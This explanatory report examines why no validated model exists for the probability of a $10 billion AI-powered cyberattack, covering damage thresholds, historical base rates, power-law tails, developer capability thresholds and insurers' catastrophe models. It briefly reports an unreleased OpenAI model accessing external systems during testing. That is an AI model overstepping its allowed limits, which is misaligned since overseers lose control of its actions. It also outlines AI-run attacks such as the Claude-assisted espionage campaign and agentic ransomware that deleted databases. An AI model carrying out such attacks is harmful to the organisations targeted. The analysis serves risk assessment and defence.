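# Why there is no accepted model for the probability of a large AI-powered cyberattack

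## What the estimate must state, and who needs it

An AI-powered cyberattack is an attack on computer systems that artificial intelligence makes possible, materially more likely to succeed, or materially more damaging. The term includes attacks by AI agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps), even when nobody told them to attack. A large cyberattack here means a single attack, or a linked campaign, that causes at least $10 billion in economic damage. AI developers, governments and insurers want to know how likely such an attack is. Researchers have published partial models since December 2025, but there is still no established, validated model for estimating the probability.

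In 2017, Russia attacked Ukraine with NotPetya, malware that spread far beyond the country. In *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, Halstead and Righetti (2026) put the damage at about $10 billion. They think it plausible that NotPetya and WannaCry, another outbreak that year, were the most economically damaging cyberattacks ever. A large attack would therefore be roughly as damaging as the worst on record.

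A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that an attacker can use, and an exploit is the code that uses it. Finding the flaw and writing the exploit are separate tasks that take different skills. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the product's maker does not yet know about, so there is no patch (a software update that fixes the flaw). Even after the maker releases a patch, users take time to install it, and their machines stay open to attack until they do. A worm, such as NotPetya or WannaCry, is malicious software that spreads from one computer to the next by itself, so the attacker does not have to break into each one.

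### Four choices that come before any number

The probability of a large AI-powered cyberattack can be estimated only after someone specifies how much damage counts as large, what period the estimate covers, what part AI must play, and which AI models are available with which safeguards.

The most obvious thing the estimate must state is its damage threshold. Halstead and Righetti estimate that WannaCry cost about $1 billion. On their figures, both of the 2017 worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, meet a threshold of $1 billion (WannaCry only just), only NotPetya meets one of $10 billion, and no past attack meets one of $100 billion. The estimate must also state which kinds of damage count. Halstead and Righetti include lost revenue, reduced consumption, repair costs and costs to insurers, but exclude effects on health and politics. By that measure Stuxnet, the worm that the United States and Israel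 used against Iranian nuclear centrifuges, was a fairly small event, although its geopolitical effects may have been important. Finally, the estimate must state whether the threshold applies to a single incident or a yearly total. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that cybercrime already costs hundreds of billions of dollars. Many small attacks can add up to a sum like that in a year without a single large one.

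The estimate must also state its time window. A 20% chance per year becomes a 67% chance over five years if the risk stays level and each year is independent of the others. Neither assumption is safe here, because AI models change within months and a first large attack could frighten organisations into better security or inspire copycats. Halstead and Righetti found these effects too hard to model, so they estimated the damage from the first major attack only.

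The definition above depends on the difference AI made to an attack, whatever its share of the work, and that difference can be hard to determine. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recounts an espionage campaign that the AI developer Anthropic investigated in 2025, in which a Chinese state-sponsored group had an AI system carry out 80–90% of the tactical operations. Even so, the campaign may not have depended on AI, since a state may have had enough skilled people to do the same work by hand. In other cases, attackers might do almost everything themselves and use AI only for the one exploit that they could not have written.

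An AI system can also be the attacker. In August 2026, eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* reported that an unreleased OpenAI model had accessed external systems during internal cyber testing. A risk model that includes only attacks by criminals and states omits such events.

To say how much difference AI makes, an analyst also needs to estimate the risk without it. This is the baseline risk, and the risk that the AI capability adds is the marginal risk. Published work uses different baselines. Halstead and Righetti use a world in which AI improves no further. Murray and colleagues, in a report led by the organisation SaferAI, start from attackers who make little or no use of AI. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, gives the tools of 2021 as an example of a baseline. Help that current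 models already give to attackers is thus part of the baseline for Halstead and Righetti but part of the marginal risk for Murray and colleagues, so their marginal figures must be adjusted before they can be compared. Jackson and colleagues also warn that comparing each new model with earlier AI systems may lead people to accept, step by step, a risk that they would have refused as a whole. For example, ten releases that each add two percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster add twenty in total, even though each increase looks small.

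Last, the estimate must state how developers release their models and with what safeguards. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, and anyone can then download the model, run it and try to remove its safeguards. Others keep the weights and sell access through their own servers, where they can refuse requests and watch for abuse. Halstead and Righetti assume by default that developers release the weights with no safeguards. They also asked cybersecurity experts and experienced forecasters about two more cautious policies, proprietary access with safeguards and a four-month head start for vetted defenders. The median respondents expected both policies to lower the risk, but there was wide disagreement about how much. The same capability can therefore carry different probabilities under different company policies, and those policies can change quickly. OpenAI's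 *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) gave GPT-6.1 Astra as an example of a model that the company was holding back until it met its safety standards. An estimate for 2027 would have to state whether a model like that is available to the public.

### Expected damage and the tail

Suppose that all four choices are fixed, and the estimate is a 20% chance per year of one attack that costs $10 billion. The expected damage is then 0.2 × $10 billion = $2 billion per year. Halstead and Righetti use this example. Expected damage is an average over possible years, weighted by their probability, so it need not match the damage in any actual year. In this example, on average, four years out of five have no damage and one has $10 billion.

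Very different worlds share the same average. The table compares the 20% case with two other invented ones.

| What can happen in a year | Expected damage | Chance of more than $1 billion | Chance of more than $5 billion | Chance of more than $50 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damage of $2 billion, every year | $2 billion | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 20% chance of one $10 billion attack | $2 billion | 20% | 20% | 0% |
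| 2% chance of one $100 billion attack | $2 billion | 2% | 2% | 2% |

The three right-hand columns hold exceedance probabilities. An exceedance probability, P(D > x), is the chance that damage D in a given period is greater than an amount x. Plotting this probability for every x gives a curve, and the area under the curve equals the expected damage. A short, high curve and a long, low one can enclose the same area, so the expected damage alone can't distinguish between them. A government that put aside $2 billion a year could pay for the damage in the top row as it arose, but would need to save for fifty years to cover the disaster in the bottom row, which might happen in the first year.

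Marginal risk is the difference between two such calculations. If a new AI capability raises the yearly chance of the $10 billion attack from 20% to 30%, expected damage rises from $2 billion to $3 billion, so the marginal expected damage is $1 billion. If the capability instead leaves the chance at 20% but raises the attack's damage to $15 billion, the marginal expected damage is the same. A policymaker would want to know which had happened, because the remedies differ.

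### The basic equation

Nobody can observe the 20% directly, so analysts build it up from parts. In its simplest form the calculation is:

expected damage per year = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per successful attack, less what defence prevents.

Murray and colleagues use the first four terms in all their models. The last term stands for improvements in defence, some of which may come from AI. If an analyst has already allowed for these improvements in the chance of success, subtracting them again would count them twice.

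An example with invented numbers shows how the parts combine. Suppose 100 groups each make two attempts a year, one attempt in a thousand succeeds, and each success causes $10 billion in damage. That gives 200 attempts, an average of 0.2 successes and $2 billion in expected damage per year. If better defence stops half of the attacks that would have succeeded, expected damage falls to $1 billion a year.

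The 0.2 is an average count rather than a probability, because some years could bring two successes. The chance of at least one success is 1 minus the chance that every attempt fails. With 200 independent attempts, that is 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Halstead and Righetti combine classes of attacker in the same way, with the formula 1 − ∏(1 − pᵢ), where pᵢ is the chance that class i carries out an attack and ∏ means the terms are multiplied together.

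The chance of at least one success depends on whether the attempts are independent. Suppose all 100 groups rely on one shared exploit, which has a one-in-a-thousand chance of working, and that if it works, all 200 attempts succeed. The average is still 0.2 successes per year, but the chance of at least one is now 0.1%. Real attackers are somewhere between fully independent and fully linked. They buy, steal and copy one another's tools, and their successes may become more closely linked if many of them use the same few AI models.

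AI can affect every term. Increasing each of the first four by 50% multiplies expected damage by about five. Errors multiply in the same way, and analysts can account for them with Monte Carlo simulation. The analyst gives each input a range instead of a single value. A computer then draws a random value from each range, multiplies the values together, records the result and repeats this many thousands of times.

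Before any improvement in defence, the middle values above give an expected damage of $2 billion. If the analyst is 90% sure of each of the four terms to within a factor of three either way, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, then 90% of the results for expected damage fall between roughly $0.2 billion and $18 billion. Their mean is close to $5 billion, more than double the original estimate, because a few very high results pull it up. If all four errors always go the same way, the range widens to between $25 million and $162 billion.

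These ranges describe the analyst's uncertainty about the average, but they do not give the chance of a large attack in a particular year. To estimate that chance, the analyst must also simulate individual years, drawing the number of successful attacks and the cost of each, and then count the share of simulated years in which at least one attack costs more than $10 billion. Murray and colleagues express their results as expected annual damage, so the probability of a $10 billion attack cannot be derived from those results, even if they are accurate.

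Halstead and Righetti cite evidence that splitting the equation into finer parts makes estimates more accurate in some cases, since the parts can be easier to judge than the whole. They also give reasons to stop early. Parameters tend to be correlated, which amplifies error, and each extra one gives the modeller another choice that outsiders find hard to check. Simple forecasting models generally do at least as well as complex ones, especially where data are sparse, and data on large cyberattacks are very sparse. The next sections take up the terms of the equation, beginning with how often large attacks have happened.

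### Who needs the number

AI developers now have a legal reason to care how large a disaster could be. California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, and New York's RAISE Act require developers of the most advanced models to publish and follow frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. SB 53 sets its threshold for economic harm at $1 billion. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet SB 53 and the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. The framework covers the risk that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths, or to $1 billion of damage or losses, in a single incident. Deciding whether a model would "materially contribute" requires the same judgement about AI's causal role as the estimate itself.

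OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a far higher threshold. It counts harm as severe only if thousands of people die or suffer grave injuries, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI explains that it set the threshold high so that the gravest risks get proportionate attention. This version dates from April 2025, and eWeek reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was preparing another. When OpenAI (2026) published the governance document in May 2026, it called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, so the company applies two thresholds that differ by a factor of more than a hundred. Jackson and colleagues report that xAI uses a different definition: more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or from cyberterrorism against critical infrastructure.

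A single probability for a $10 billion attack would fit none of these definitions exactly. An exceedance curve would serve all the monetary definitions, because each reader could look up the probability for the amount that applies.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, meaning the risk of society-wide harm, to test for and mitigate that risk. OpenAI states in its governance document, which is also its public summary for the Code of Practice, that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyber offence. The document's three cyber tiers describe what a model can do, from giving no better help than public sources to attacking well-defended systems without human intervention, but they don't include a probability of harm.

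Murray and colleagues add that defenders could use the estimate to direct their spending to the steps of an attack where AI helps most, people who design tests of AI models could see which new test would remove the most uncertainty, and regulators could set limits in terms of expected harm. Extreme losses matter more to an insurer than the average loss, because one extreme year can exhaust its capital. None of these users can determine from the estimate alone how much risk to accept. Halstead and Righetti leave that question open and note that there is little consensus on it in AI governance.

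### Capability thresholds as a substitute

Without a probability estimate, AI companies mostly rely on capability thresholds. A company describes in advance something a dangerous model could do, tests its models for signs of that ability, and commits to stronger safeguards once a model shows it.

OpenAI's framework has two such thresholds for cybersecurity. A model counts as High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. OpenAI must then have safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it. A model counts as Critical if, without human intervention, it can find zero-days in many well-protected critical systems and write working exploits for them, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. The framework then calls for a halt to further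 development until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards and security controls.

OpenAI makes the decision in stages. It first runs automated tests, with scores set beforehand as warning signs. Its internal Safety Advisory Group weighs the results with other evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw dangerous behaviour out of the model. The group then reviews a second report, on the safeguards and the remaining risk, and makes a recommendation to the company's leadership. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. In *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, the company classified Astra as its first model at that level.

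Murray and colleagues object that none of this measures risk. A company that does not know how large the risk was before it added a safeguard cannot know how much the safeguard reduced it, or show that the reduction was enough. In terms of the equation, a capability test bears mainly on the chance of success. It provides little information about how many attackers there are, what they want or how much damage a successful attack would do. A model also gets the same test result whether its developer publishes the weights or restricts access to a few vetted customers, though the risk almost certainly differs between the two cases.

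Jackson and colleagues, who compared the main developers' published thresholds, add that nearly all of them are yes-or-no cut-offs that depend on undefined words such as "meaningful" and "significant". Google's threshold uses a risk term, "additional expected harm at severe scale", but gives no figure for it. The developer Magic sets a more concrete threshold, a tenfold fall in what it costs an expert attacker to discover new zero-days or break critical infrastructure. An early version of OpenAI's framework also had a number, a doubling of an operator's productivity on key cyber tasks, but OpenAI later dropped it for reasons that Jackson and colleagues could not establish.

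OpenAI's own documents provide the basis for a reply. OpenAI notes in its framework that some of the harms it worries about have never happened but may still require significant safeguards. A developer that waited for a reliable frequency could not act until after the first disaster. On this view, the thresholds serve as a warning, which can work without a probability. OpenAI describes them as a guide for spotting progress in capability and planning its response, and it has treated models as above a threshold when it could not prove they were below it. Beyond capability, its safeguards report must cover how harm could occur, how well each safeguard works and what risk remains. By November 2026, OpenAI was judging at each stage whether the combined protections were sufficient for a model's capabilities and the access it had.

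This is a good way to decide when to act, but it helps much less in deciding how much to do. The framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and without an estimate of that risk, the company that wants to release the model has to judge for itself what is sufficient. The problem is clearest in a clause on competitors. If another developer releases an equally capable model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, provided that it says so publicly, stays more protective than the competitor and judges that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk. That last judgement requires comparing total risk before and after the change, and a capability threshold cannot provide that comparison.

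The estimate needed is an exceedance curve for a stated period, drawn once with the AI capability and once without. It should state its assumptions about release and use a method whose earlier results somebody has compared with what then happened. Published work is still far from that. Halstead and Righetti find few published risk models that explain how AI cyber capabilities might lead to harm, and their own model covers only worms that destroy data. Murray and colleagues cover nine kinds of attack and describe their work as, to their knowledge, one of the first attempts at a systematic procedure. They published their numbers so that experts could pinpoint where they disagree, and they advise against using the exact figures to make decisions yet.

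## Evidence from past cyberattacks

The simplest way to estimate the probability of a large cyberattack is to calculate a base rate, the average number of past attacks per year. For attacks that cost $10 billion or more, the count since 1998 could be zero, one or ten, depending on which damage figures are used. All of those attacks also happened before AI could help attackers much.

### A dataset of large attacks

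Johansmeyer (2026), in *Rewriting History*, lists 24 events between 1998 and 2024. To qualify, an event must have caused at least $800 million of damage in 2025 dollars and affected a significant number of victims. Johansmeyer does not define "significant number" exactly, but Halstead and Righetti, who corresponded with him, report that more than 25 affected companies would definitely be enough and more than 10 plausibly would. Losses that fall on a single company don't count, however large. Johansmeyer gave the attack on Equifax, a credit-reporting company, as an example of such an exclusion when he described an earlier version of the list, with 21 events, in War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*. The list also includes the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, which resulted from a faulty software update, not an attack.

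The damage figures are much less reliable than the list itself. Johansmeyer found 93 estimates in 20 sources, many of them popular articles that rank the worst computer viruses and give no method. He acknowledges the problem, calling his figure for the oldest event, a 1998 virus named Chernobyl, "loosely ring-fenced guesswork". His chosen figures add up to about $356 billion in 2025 dollars. Two email worms, SoBig (2003) and MyDoom (2004), account for about $73 billion each, together 41% of the total. For both, he gave weight to estimates from mi2g, a security firm that published no method and that critics accused of spreading fear. Halstead and Righetti consider the dataset's figures for both worms substantial overestimates, and report that estimates for SoBig at a 2003 hearing of the US House of Representatives ranged from $500 million to $30 billion.

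A few doubtful cost estimates can change how past cyberattacks compare with the average. The US government called NotPetya the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. Johansmeyer disputed this in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Cyber Attacks in Perspective* because NotPetya cost about 30% less than the average event in his data. In the 2026 version, NotPetya is still below average, at $13 billion against $14.8 billion. But excluding SoBig and MyDoom, whose figures are doubtful, lowers the average to $9.6 billion, well below NotPetya's cost.

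The dataset's dates are more reliable than its damage estimates, and they show that major worms became much rarer. Of the 17 worms in the 2024 version, 13 appeared before 2005 and only two, WannaCry and NotPetya, after 2008. Halstead and Righetti think the decline is real. Independent counts of infected machines confirm that many of the early worms spread widely, and worms later became harder to write. Email filters began to stop most of the messages that carried them. After Microsoft changed the default update settings of Windows XP in 2004, the share of users with up-to-date systems rose from 5% to 90%. Calleja and colleagues, cited by Halstead and Righetti, estimate that ILOVEYOU, a worm released in 2000, took two person-weeks to develop. Halstead and Righetti think WannaCry and NotPetya each took at least a person-year of work and state-level skill.

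Johansmeyer concludes that catastrophic events have become less frequent and less damaging. By his figures, 82% of the damage occurred from 1998 to 2004, and the total since 1998 is only slightly more than natural disasters cost in 2024. The fall in damage is less certain than the fall in the number of worms because of how he chose between conflicting damage estimates. For ILOVEYOU, Klez and SoBig, all from 2003 or earlier, he used a figure at or near the top of the range. For the 2023 theft of data through MOVEit, a file-transfer product, he used $1 billion, although another estimate was $15.8 billion. He had reasons for this, including a check of the underlying records, but at the higher figure MOVEit would have cost more than NotPetya.

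Widespread events have also become more frequent again. Johansmeyer's *Recent cyber catastrophes show an intensifying trend*, published in The Loop, estimates that the four latest cost a combined $5.7 billion. They include the 2024 attacks on CDK, whose software runs car dealerships, and Change Healthcare, which processes American medical payments. The total includes $1.6 billion for Change Healthcare, a figure taken from an article about the losses its owner, UnitedHealth, expected, so it may leave out the losses of hospitals and pharmacies.

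### What WannaCry and NotPetya cost

Losses from the two worms of 2017 are better documented than those from the early worms, but it is still uncertain whether NotPetya's losses exceeded $10 billion. The usual figure of $10 billion came from the White House. The security firm Cybereason's running total for all companies that had reported losses was $1.2 billion. The Council on Foreign Relations lists losses of $200–300 million at the shipping company Maersk, $300 million at FedEx and about $150 million at the food company Mondelez. The drug maker Merck lost $300 million in one quarter and expected to lose about as much in the next.

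Much of the difference may lie with companies that NotPetya never infected. In *Pirates without Borders*, Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva (2020) found that the disruption spread from infected firms to their customers and amplified the initial drop in profits fourfold. Customers with few alternative suppliers lost more. As Halstead and Righetti explain, the researchers added up $1.8 billion in reported losses at eight infected firms outside Ukraine, then compared those firms' suppliers and customers with similar companies that had no such connection. Customers' revenue was $7.3 billion lower than the comparison implied. The total is $9.1 billion in 2017 dollars, or about $12.4 billion in 2026 dollars.

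This estimate could be too high or too low. Lost revenue can overstate the loss to society, because one company's lost sale may be a rival's gain or may just happen a few months later. But the study leaves out governments and all Ukrainian companies, and about three-quarters of the infections were in Ukraine. Halstead and Righetti get roughly $17 billion after accounting for Ukraine, including its lower incomes.

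Halstead and Righetti also estimate the worldwide damage from Ukraine's losses. Ukraine's finance minister put the country's loss at 0.5% of GDP, about $560 million, or some $1,100 per infected machine. Scaling the per-machine loss to the income of each affected country gives only $2.6 billion worldwide. Halstead and Righetti trust this result less because nobody can verify the minister's figure, and they settle on damage on the order of $10 billion. The research organisation RAND gave a range of $3 billion to $57 billion, but Johansmeyer rejected both ends as outliers.

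Halstead and Righetti found no rigorous estimate of WannaCry's total cost, so they made two. The first multiplies NotPetya's cost per infected machine, about $17,000, by WannaCry's 230,000 infections. They treat the result, about $4 billion, as an upper limit because WannaCry did less damage to each machine. The second starts from a published cost of £6 million for hospitals and specialist clinics in England's National Health Service. Extending this to the rest of the health service and then to the world gives about $1 billion, though they have little confidence in the steps. The result depends heavily on the starting figure, and Britain's health department put the cost to the service at £92 million. If the world economy lost the same share of its income as the service lost of its budget, the two published costs imply a global cost between $4.4 billion and $68 billion. Halstead and Righetti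 consider $1–4 billion credible, but WannaCry would also be a large attack if its cost were near the top of the wider range.

### From a count to a probability

Suppose that NotPetya was the only attack to cost $10 billion. One attack in the 28 years from 1998 to 2025 gives a rate of 1/28, or about 3.6% a year. If attacks occur independently and at a constant rate, the exact 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 0.1% to 20%. The chance of seeing at least one such attack in 28 years is 2.5% at the lowest rate in the interval, and the chance of seeing at most one is 2.5% at the highest. The table gives the rates and intervals for the other possible counts.

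| Damage figures accepted | Attacks of $10 billion or more, 1998–2025 | Average per year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| NotPetya cost less than $10 billion, as did all others | 0 | 0 | Up to 0.11 |
| Only NotPetya reached $10 billion | 1 | 0.036 | 0.001 to 0.20 |
| All of Johansmeyer's figures, in 2025 dollars | 10 | 0.36 | 0.17 to 0.66 |

The estimated rate also depends on the period chosen. Nine of the ten attacks in the bottom row happened before 2009, so Johansmeyer's figures give 0.82 attacks a year for 1998–2008 and 0.06 a year for 2009–2025. An analyst who thinks the internet of 2003 has little bearing on today's would drop the early years. That would leave only NotPetya, or no attacks if NotPetya cost less than $10 billion.

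The assumption of independence also fails. In April 2017, a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked exploits developed by the US National Security Agency, and both WannaCry and NotPetya used them within months. When attacks cluster like this, the intervals understate the uncertainty. Waiting for more data is also impractical. Ten events would determine the rate to within about a factor of two, but at 3.6% a year they would take 280 years.

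No past attack has cost $100 billion, according to the figures above that Johansmeyer or Halstead and Righetti accept. The rate of such attacks could still be well above zero. If they happened at an average rate of 2.5% a year, there would be about a 50% chance of seeing none in 28 years. At 11% a year, the chance would be about 5%, so the record rules out only rates above about 11% at the usual 95% confidence level.

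### How fast the probability falls with size

An analyst can also estimate the rate of $100 billion attacks from smaller ones by assuming how fast the probability falls as the damage grows. Cyber losses seem to be heavy-tailed, with a few extreme events making up most of the total. In the Cyentia Institute's *IRIS2020 Xtreme* (2020), a study of 103 extreme loss events, NotPetya alone caused nearly 20% of the losses. Frequency was also a poor guide to cost, as 25 attacks on web applications caused $2 billion in losses, while 22 attacks through known flaws with available patches caused $8 billion.

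A power law is a common model for heavy tails. For attacks that cost at least $10 billion, it takes the form P(D > x) = (x / $10 billion)^−α, where D is the damage and the exponent α sets how quickly the probability falls. Each tenfold increase in damage multiplies the probability by 10^−α. The table below combines three exponents with the base rate of 3.6% a year. Its last two columns show the average damage of an attack above $10 billion if no attack can cost more than $1 trillion or $10 trillion.

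| Exponent α | Chance that a $10 billion attack reaches $100 billion | Rate of $100 billion attacks | Average damage, limit of $1 trillion | Average damage, limit of $10 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 25% | 0.9% a year | $143 billion | $381 billion |
| 1 | 10% | 0.36% a year | $56 billion | $79 billion |
| 1.5 | 3% | 0.11% a year | $28 billion | $29 billion |

The upper limit on damage hardly affects the average when the exponent is 1.5, but largely determines it when the exponent is 0.6. Nobody has observed an attack anywhere near that limit, so the analyst has to set it by imagining the worst possible attack. Without a limit, the average is infinite for any exponent of 1 or less.

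There have been too few past attacks to estimate the exponent precisely. A standard fit to the ten attacks above $10 billion in Johansmeyer's data gives an exponent of 1.0, with a 95% interval from about 0.5 to 1.8. That interval implies a 2% to 32% chance that a $10 billion attack reaches $100 billion. This range does not account for errors in the damage figures.

### Attacks that involved AI

All these calculations assume that the future will resemble the past, but AI can change who is able to attack. Since 2009, the only major worms in Johansmeyer's data have been the two that followed the leak of the National Security Agency's exploits. The frequency of major worms therefore partly reflects how rarely exploits of that quality reach people willing to use them. If AI models can write such exploits, attackers would no longer have to wait for a leak, and the historical rate would describe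 only the risk without AI.

A rise in the rate of $10 billion attacks could take years to show up in the count. Even if AI multiplied the 3.6% by five, there would still be a 70% chance of two years without such an attack. Smaller attacks that involved AI are therefore worth examining for early signs of a rise.

The best-known case is the Chinese espionage campaign of 2025, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and announced in *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025). The attackers used Anthropic's Claude against about 30 targets. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* reported that these included technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Some outside researchers doubted Anthropic's account. BleepingComputer's *Anthropic claims of Claude AI-automated cyberattacks met with doubt* (2025) reported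 that critics called it overstated or even "made up". The AI researcher Yann LeCun accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten people into regulating open-source models out of existence.

Outsiders can't easily settle the dispute, because Anthropic holds the evidence. One of its staff told CyberScoop that he could not disclose everything that pointed to China. It is plausible that AI can do much of the work in an attack, since researchers at New York University had already automated large parts of a ransomware attack with a public version of ChatGPT. (Ransomware encrypts a victim's data so that the attacker can demand payment.) But even if Anthropic is right about how much of the work Claude did, the case adds little to an estimate of economic damage, because the attackers aimed to steal information, which has no obvious price.

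Anthropic's later report *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes more operations, which the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. A Russian espionage group used AI at every stage, from choosing targets to sorting stolen data, and took more than 300,000 national identity records from a North African government agency. Criminals whom Anthropic links to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion, used AI agents to do nearly all of the work of breaking into a software provider and extracting data belonging to about 200 of its customers. In another breach of a software provider, the attacker used Claude to help take data from thousands of customer organisations.

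Breaches of software providers could add up to a large attack, because a single intrusion can harm many organisations at once. The MOVEit thefts also reached many organisations, through a flaw in a product they all ran, but Johansmeyer's figure for them is only a tenth of the $10 billion threshold. Anthropic also argues that individuals can now sustain campaigns that would have required many skilled people a year earlier. That would mean more people could carry out such campaigns, but the cases can't be used to estimate how many, because Anthropic sees only the misuse of its own models and chose the most notable examples. The attackers also didn't have the best AI available. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models, which are more capable and have extra safeguards.

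In July 2026 the security company Sysdig reported what it considers the first ransomware attack run by an AI agent from start to finish. *JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026) describes how the agent broke into a server, moved on to a production database, encrypted configuration data, deleted databases and left a ransom note. The agent ran more than 600 separate pieces of code. After one failed login, it found the fault and issued a correction in 31 seconds. Clark's evidence that the attack was automated includes this speed and the explanatory comments throughout the code, which people rarely write in commands they will use only once.

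A person was still heavily involved. In CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, Clark said a human had chosen the victim and set up the servers behind the attack. The agent also used a database password it had not found during the intrusion, which suggests someone had obtained it earlier. Sysdig had seen no other victims at that point.

The extortion was badly run. The agent never saved the encryption key, so the victim could not have recovered the data by paying. The payment address belongs to a live wallet but also matches an example in Bitcoin's documentation, so Clark can't tell whether the attacker controlled it or the model reproduced it from its training data. In Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026), the analyst Aaron Walton judged the operator to be unskilled, which suggests that AI supplied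 much of the ability. The agent relied on old, known weaknesses in a neglected system, and Clark gives no figure for the victim's loss. The case is evidence that ransomware may need less skill than before, but not that AI agents can cause damage on the scale of NotPetya.

### Data that would improve the estimate

The most careful estimate of NotPetya's cost was possible because some of the infected companies had reported their losses. Governments could require all organisations, public and private, to report lost output and repair costs from serious attacks once these are known. Reports of smaller attacks would also help analysts estimate how quickly the probability falls as losses increase. With 400 reliable losses above a common threshold, instead of ten, the 95% interval around an exponent of 1 would shrink to about 0.9–1.1. The chance that a loss above the threshold is at least ten times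 the threshold would then be between 8% and 13%. Analysts would still have to assume that the largest attacks follow the same pattern as the smaller ones.

Victims' reports would not be enough, because much of the harm falls on others. VoxEU cites a four-hour blackout in a major city for which the only known figure is the damage to the hacked electricity distributor. Investigators would need to trace losses to customers, as Crosignani and colleagues did.

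Investigators should keep a record of near misses, noting how far each one went, what stopped it and whether the same defence would work again. The Conficker worm infected about ten million machines in 2008, but its makers never used them for a major attack, apparently because they feared prosecution, according to Halstead and Righetti. WannaCry spread for only about seven hours before a researcher found a way to stop it. The record should also include incidents in which an AI model reaches outside systems during a test, as happened at OpenAI.

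Investigators also need a standard way to describe AI's role. Anthropic looks at how much speed, scale and depth AI adds to an attack, while Clark looks at whether a person or a model made the decisions. A common form could list the steps a model carried out, the decisions people made, and what attackers of similar skill had achieved without AI. The last item is the hardest to establish, but it is needed to estimate marginal risk. The Sysdig attack, for example, was cruder than GTG-1002 but may have depended more on AI.

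## How insurers model cyber catastrophes

Insurers have no more past attacks to learn from than anyone else, but they still have to set prices and hold enough capital to pay claims. They use catastrophe models, which simulate many possible disasters and the losses each would cause. Modellers usually express the results as return periods. Losses have a 0.5% chance of exceeding the 1-in-200-year loss in any one year, and about a 5% chance of exceeding it at least once in ten years.

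An estimate of large attacks needs an exceedance curve, which gives the yearly chance of losses above each size. Insurers' figures resemble one, but they cover only insured losses, and their frequencies rest largely on expert judgement. Two leading models put the yearly chance of roughly the same loss at 2% and 0.5%.

### From a simulated event to a loss curve

A model starts with a catalogue of possible events, each with an assigned frequency. The longest-established cyber models come from CyberCube, Moody's and Guidewire (Cyence). *AI Catastrophe Risk*, by Laux, Anderson and Tenenbaum of CyberCube, describes how the company builds its catalogue. Each event combines an attacker, a method, a technology that many firms depend on, and an impact.

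The model then identifies the firms the event would reach. For cloud outages, Moody's RMS Cyber Version 10 uses data on cloud use from the security-ratings company BitSight, according to Uddagiri's *Introducing Moody's RMS Cyber Solutions Version 10.0*. Version 10 also lets an insurer assume that a particular technology provider has failed and estimate the cost. This helps insurers find weak points but does not show how likely the failure is.

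Insurers then estimate the loss at each firm, which depends heavily on its revenue and on how long it has to stop work. The number of firms affected is a poor guide to the total loss. Guy Carpenter's *Behind the Firewall* (2025) gives preliminary insured losses of $500 million for the MOVEit thefts, which affected about 2,620 organisations, and $50 million for the Change Healthcare attack, which affected about 63,000. That is roughly $190,000 per organisation for MOVEit and $800 for Change Healthcare.

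The model then applies the terms of each policy. A policy has a deductible, which the customer pays, and a limit, above which the insurer pays nothing. Cover for lost business often starts only after a waiting period of several hours. After the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, firms had 90% of affected systems running again within 12 hours, so much of the disruption fell within the waiting period. Insurance Insider US's *Stringent event wordings could reduce 1-in-100-year US cyber loss by 55%-65%* reported CyberCube's finding that the strictest clauses on widespread events could also cut insurers' 1-in-100-year US loss by up to 65%, with no change in the attack or the damage it does.

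Finally, the modeller runs a Monte Carlo simulation to produce thousands of possible years and ranks them by loss. For Guidewire's *2025 US Cyber Industry Exposure Database and Loss Curve* (2025), Guidewire and the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter simulated 10,000 years for the US market, so the 100th-worst year gives the 1-in-100-year loss. They drew one curve for the largest event in each year and another for each year's total loss.

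On the curve for yearly totals, the 1-in-100-year loss was 174% of the premiums collected. Ordinary claims made up 69 percentage points, and a single catastrophe of $9.9 billion made up the other 105. These figures imply premiums of about $9.4 billion and total claims of about $16.4 billion. Treating the total as the cost of one attack would overstate that cost by about two-thirds.

### Frequencies without a long record

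Hurricane modellers follow much the same steps, but they have far better evidence of how often events occur. The official record of Atlantic hurricanes goes back to 1851, and physics limits where storms can form and how strong they can become. Storms also don't adapt to people's defences the way attackers do.

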